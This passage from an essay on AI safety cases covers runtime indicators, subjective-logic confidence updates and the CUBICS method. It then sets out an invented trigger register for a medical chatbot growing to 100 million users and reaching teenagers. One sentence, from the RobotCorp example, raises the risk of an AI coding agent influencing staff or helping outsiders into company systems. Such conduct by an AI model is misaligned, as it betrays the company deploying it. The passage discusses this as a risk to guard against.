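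The people who designed the form also filled it in, and they leave user studies to future work, so there is no evidence yet that it helps other engineers find more defeaters or deal with them sooner. The "Who?" section records who examined the defeater, but the form has no field for a deadline or for the person who must act, and a product that gains users every week needs both.

### Tying a claim to a measurement

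UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, requires safety performance indicators. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator is a quantity that the developer measures in use and compares with a threshold. Crossing the threshold counts against a particular claim in the safety case. Some indicators are lagging, such as the number of accidents, and others are leading, such as the number of low-confidence classifications. For a chatbot, the share of questions that fit no tested group would be a leading indicator.

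Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use indicators to raise and lower confidence in a claim by degrees. Subjective logic divides an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to one. After *r* successes and *s* failures,

belief = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2).

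Their example is a vision system that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add some uncertainty by hand, because the test images may not be good enough.

On the road, a monitor checks ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a failure if the system misses at least half of the nearby cones. The update first adds the new evidence to the old, which reduces uncertainty, then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the number of failed frames. Confidence therefore drops immediately after a failure but grows slowly otherwise.

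Herd, Heinemann and colleagues tried this on simulated drives. Belief fell when the system missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others, and then slowly recovered. It rose during a drive without violations, and a short night drive left a lot of uncertainty. The rule worked as they intended, but they did not check whether the resulting confidence predicts accidents. They also designed the penalty to depart from ordinary Bayesian updating, so a belief of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance that the claim is true.

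The simulator also gave the monitor the position of every cone. A real car can't identify the cones it missed, just as a chatbot's developer doesn't know about dangerous answers that nobody noticed.

### When the mix of conditions changes

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) applies subjective logic to a system whose failure rate depends on its surroundings. The paper divides those surroundings into situations, such as a rainy night, and counts successes and failures in each. The overall estimate weights each situation by how often it occurs. If the system puts the probability of rain at 80%, a failure adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for dry weather. A chatbot developer could treat uncertainty about a user's age in the same way.

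In a simulation of 5,000 operating cycles, the estimates for eight situations converged on the failure rates that Herd and colleagues had set, and the rarer situations kept more uncertainty. They then tested an object detector on real road images. These are the results for pedestrians:

| Conditions | Found | Missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
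| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

Pooling the situations hides the poor result in fog and how little evidence supports it. Keeping them separate left the overall estimate at 65% but made its stated uncertainty 21 times larger. If a tenth of the pedestrians appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, the overall rate would fall to about 61%, and that figure would depend heavily on data on 22 people.

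The method needs correct labels. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labeled some clear-day results as fog, the detector looked better in fog than it was. The method also never reduces the weight of old results, so its estimate can lag when a system is getting worse.

CUBICS normally starts from a failure rate of 50% when it has no data on a situation. The worst-case formula used earlier gives 100% for the pharmacy's teenage users, whom the tests didn't cover. These aren't realistic estimates, but either one would make the missing data hard to overlook.

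### Saying what may change

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to record how a system can change during the period its safety claim covers. Its example is a fictional robotics company, RobotCorp, whose chief executive wants it to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The top claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months.

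The claim allows for updates within the three months. But if anyone changes the model version, the software around it or its permissions, the agent can no longer merge code. It can still propose changes while the company retests it. The safety case thus specifies which changes matter and how to respond without stopping work entirely.

A team of four spent 12 weeks on the trial and listed 18 defeaters (reasons the safety case might be wrong), each with a status and a severity. One was that nobody had derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. The team had no evidence yet for RobotCorp's new controls, so the trial shows only that people can write such a safety case. The list of changes that require new tests leaves out changes in users, so RobotCorp could give the agent to ten times as many engineers without triggering a check.

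### A register for a growing chatbot

A register could combine these ideas by giving every deployment assumption a measure, a trigger and someone responsible. In an invented example, a company clears a chatbot for 10 million adults who write in English or Spanish and ask it 100 million medical questions a year. The chatbot has passed all 300,000 of its medical tests, 80% of them in English and 20% in Spanish, which supports the claim that at most one answer in 100,000 is dangerous. The company will accept up to 2,000 dangerous medical answers a year, allotting 1,800 to groups it has tested and 200 to groups it hasn't.

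| Assumption and measure | Claim it supports | At approval | Trigger | Response and deadline | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total exposure: medical questions a year, at the current rate | At most 1,800 dangerous answers a year to tested groups | 100 million | 125 million | Complete more tests or stop new sign-ups, within two months | Safety director |
| User classes: share of questions in Spanish | The tests resemble real use | 20% | 22% | Add Spanish tests, within two months | Head of testing |
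| Untested groups: their questions in a monthly random sample of 30,000 | At most 200 dangerous answers a year to untested groups | 15 | 30 | Test the largest such group or restrict its answers, within two weeks | Safety director |
| Misuse: cautious estimate of serious attempts a year | Safeguards keep the added risk below its limit | 6 | 11 | Strengthen safeguards or restrict access, within one month | Head of security |
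| Review backlog: flagged conversations a day | Staff read every flag within 24 hours | 150 | 200, or any flag unread after 24 hours | Train more reviewers within two months; if a flag is late, pause sign-ups that day | Head of the review team |
| Faulty updates: medical questions answered in six hours | No faulty update affects more than 100,000 questions | 68,000 | 83,000 | Release updates to a fraction of users first, from the next update | Head of engineering |
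| Expiry: age of the safety case | All of them | New | Six months | Approve a new case or admit no new users, from that day | Board, advised by an outside reviewer |

The trigger values come from the limits in the claims and the time the company needs to respond:

- **Exposure.** At one dangerous answer in 100,000, the company could accept 150 million questions a year and still have room for a one-fifth rise in the failure rate if the mix of languages shifts. More tests take two months. ChatGPT recently grew by 20% in that time, so the trigger is 150 million divided by 1.2.
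- **Spanish.** The share can reach 24%, or 1.2 times its share of the tests, before it uses up that extra fifth. The trigger is two points lower because user shares can move that far in two months. English has a matching trigger at 94%.
- **Untested groups.** The company argues that even these groups get at most one dangerous answer per 1,000 questions. An allowance of 200 answers then permits 200,000 questions a year, which is 0.13% of 150 million, or 40 in the monthly sample. The trigger is 30 because a sample can come out low by chance. If the true share were at the limit, the sample would reach 30 about 95% of the time.
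- **Misuse.** The uplift model passes at up to 13 attempts a year, and 13 divided by 1.2 is about 11. Nobody can count attempts directly, so this is the weakest measure in the register.
- **Reviews.** The team can read 250 flags a day. If the number grows from 200 to 240 while new reviewers train, the team can still keep up.
- **Updates.** The company withdraws a faulty update within six hours. The trigger is 100,000 questions divided by 1.2.
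- **Expiry.** The safety case lasts as long as its shortest-lived evidence. Here that is the misuse estimate, which the experts wouldn't extend beyond six months.

The company had to set the first two allowances together. With 150 million questions, 24% of them in Spanish, the limit on dangerous answers to tested groups is exactly 1,800. If the company had set each allowance as though nothing else would change, two changes that were acceptable separately could together have broken the claim.

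The triggers also assume that use grows by no more than 20% in two months. If it grew by 44%, exposure would rise from 125 million to 180 million questions before the new tests were ready. The company therefore also has to check its growth rate and lower the triggers if growth speeds up.

### Ten times the users, then teenagers

With 20% growth every two months, the chatbot would take about two years to reach 100 million users. But the triggers for updates, exposure and reviews would all go off between 12 and 14 million users, within about three months. The safety case would also expire four times during those two years.

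Suppose the company ignores all this and keeps the original safety case. It reaches 100 million adult users, who ask the same mix of questions as before. Teenagers then start using the system and ask 2% of the questions.

| Claim | With 100 million adults | After teenagers arrive |
|---|---|---|
| At most one dangerous answer in 100,000 | Stands | Stands for adults; needs new evidence for teenagers |
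| At most 1,800 dangerous answers a year to tested groups | Falls: up to 10,000 | Still false |
| The tests resemble real use | Stands | Falls |
| At most 200 dangerous answers a year to untested groups | Falls: up to 500 | Falls much further: over 20,000 |
| Safeguards keep the added risk below its limit | Needs new evidence | Needs new evidence |
| Staff read every flag within 24 hours | Falls: 1,500 flags a day for a team that can read 250 | Still false |
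| No faulty update affects more than 100,000 questions | Falls: about 680,000 | Still false |

Here "falls" means the company can no longer support the claim. The chatbot may give far fewer than 10,000 dangerous answers, but the tests can't show it.

The claim about updates is the easiest to repair. If each update goes to 10% of users for its first six hours, it affects about 68,000 questions, the same as at approval. The review team needs to be at least six times as large, or the company needs another way to handle flags.

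The company would need two million clean tests in total to restore the limit of 1,800, which is 1.7 million more than it has. It could get them only if the chatbot is safe enough to pass. The company could instead argue for a limit per question, on the grounds that the new users would get worse advice without the chatbot, but it would need evidence of what they would do without it.

For misuse, the company has to ask its experts for a new estimate. The estimate stays at six attempts a year if the 90 million new users include no new attackers, but it rises to 60 if attempts grow in proportion to users, far above the 13 that the safety case allows.

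The register's trigger for untested groups can miss growth in use because it depends on those groups' share of questions, not on how many questions there are. With 100 million adults, the groups still account for 0.05% of questions, so the monthly sample still contains about 15 such questions and the trigger doesn't go off. But there are now ten times as many of these questions in the year, and the allowance of 200 answers is no longer enough. The company derived the trigger for at most 150 million questions, so it has to recalculate it whenever exposure passes that figure.

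Teenagers set off the trigger because the sample would contain about 600 of their questions. The company would miss them if it relied on the ages people give when they sign up, so someone has to look for signs of age in the questions. Once the company has two million tests for adults, it needs about 40,000 for teenagers. It also has to decide again what counts as dangerous, since an answer about dieting that is harmless to most adults could harm a 14-year-old.

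### Objections to the register

An assumption that nobody listed can still invalidate the safety case. Herd and colleagues concede that CUBICS cannot account for situations that no one has encountered or thought of, and every row in the register that measures something specific has the same limitation. The sample of questions that fit no group helps, and so does the expiry date, which forces a review even if every measurement looks fine.

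Comparison with another field can also reveal missing assumptions. Barrett and colleagues checked RobotCorp's safety case against British guidance on employees who betray their organisations. They found that the case did not address the possibility that the agent might influence staff or help an outsider get into company systems. A chatbot company could similarly check its safety case against incident records from telephone helplines. It could also count the incidents that none of its triggers covered, and treat a rising count as evidence that the register is incomplete.

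Collecting data about users can conflict with their privacy. The company needs only totals to track exposure, languages and review times. The monthly sample is more intrusive, though it includes only about one medical question in 280, and the company can remove names before anyone reads them. Age is the hardest to measure without intruding, because a reliable check would require collecting identity documents from millions of adults to find a small number of teenagers. An estimate from sampled questions is less accurate but may be good enough to show that teenagers have started using the system.

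Some business customers won't let the developer keep any of their data. Barrett and colleagues suggest that AI developers give customers a list of the conditions under which a safety claim holds, as suppliers of railway equipment do. The customer would have to check those conditions. If the customer refused, the developer could treat that customer's users as an untested group.

A company that sets its own triggers can loosen them. Gohar and colleagues warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer leaves out or misclassifies defeaters to make a safety case look stronger. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* cites the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, after which a review highlighted the danger of safety cases turning into paperwork. Publishing how each trigger was derived would make loosening harder to hide. To raise the exposure trigger from 125 million to 250 million, the company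 would have to show twice as many clean tests or accept twice as many dangerous answers, and outsiders could see which it had done. It should also keep the old values on record, as RobotCorp's safety case does with a withdrawn assumption. Somebody independent has to be able to check the company's measurements, because none of this helps if the company invents them.

People start to ignore alarms that go off too often. If each of seven measures had a 5% chance of a false alarm every month, the company would get about four false alarms a year. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop in confidence lasts for a set period. Waiting suits slow changes, such as a shift between languages, but it would be reckless when a jailbreak already works.

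False alarms also become more frequent as normal use gets closer to the trigger. If a typical sample contains 15 questions from untested groups, chance alone would push the count to the trigger of 30 about once in 200 years, compared with about every eight months if it contains 24. A company that keeps getting false alarms may be operating too close to its limit, in which case more tests would help more than a higher trigger.

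Finally, a restriction can hurt the people it is meant to protect. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) notes that stopping a robot immediately can be dangerous if it is balancing or carrying a load. Waymo's cars caused a similar problem when they waited for confirmation at dead traffic lights and blocked the junctions. A teenager who has been telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts could be worse off if it suddenly refused to reply.

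Under the register, the company pauses new sign-ups before it takes anything away from existing users, and it limits the answers an untested group can get rather than banning the group. For teenagers, the restricted version might give general information, leave out doses, and help them reach a pharmacist or a crisis line. The company should build and test that version before launch, because the two-week deadline leaves little time to do so after teenagers start using the system.
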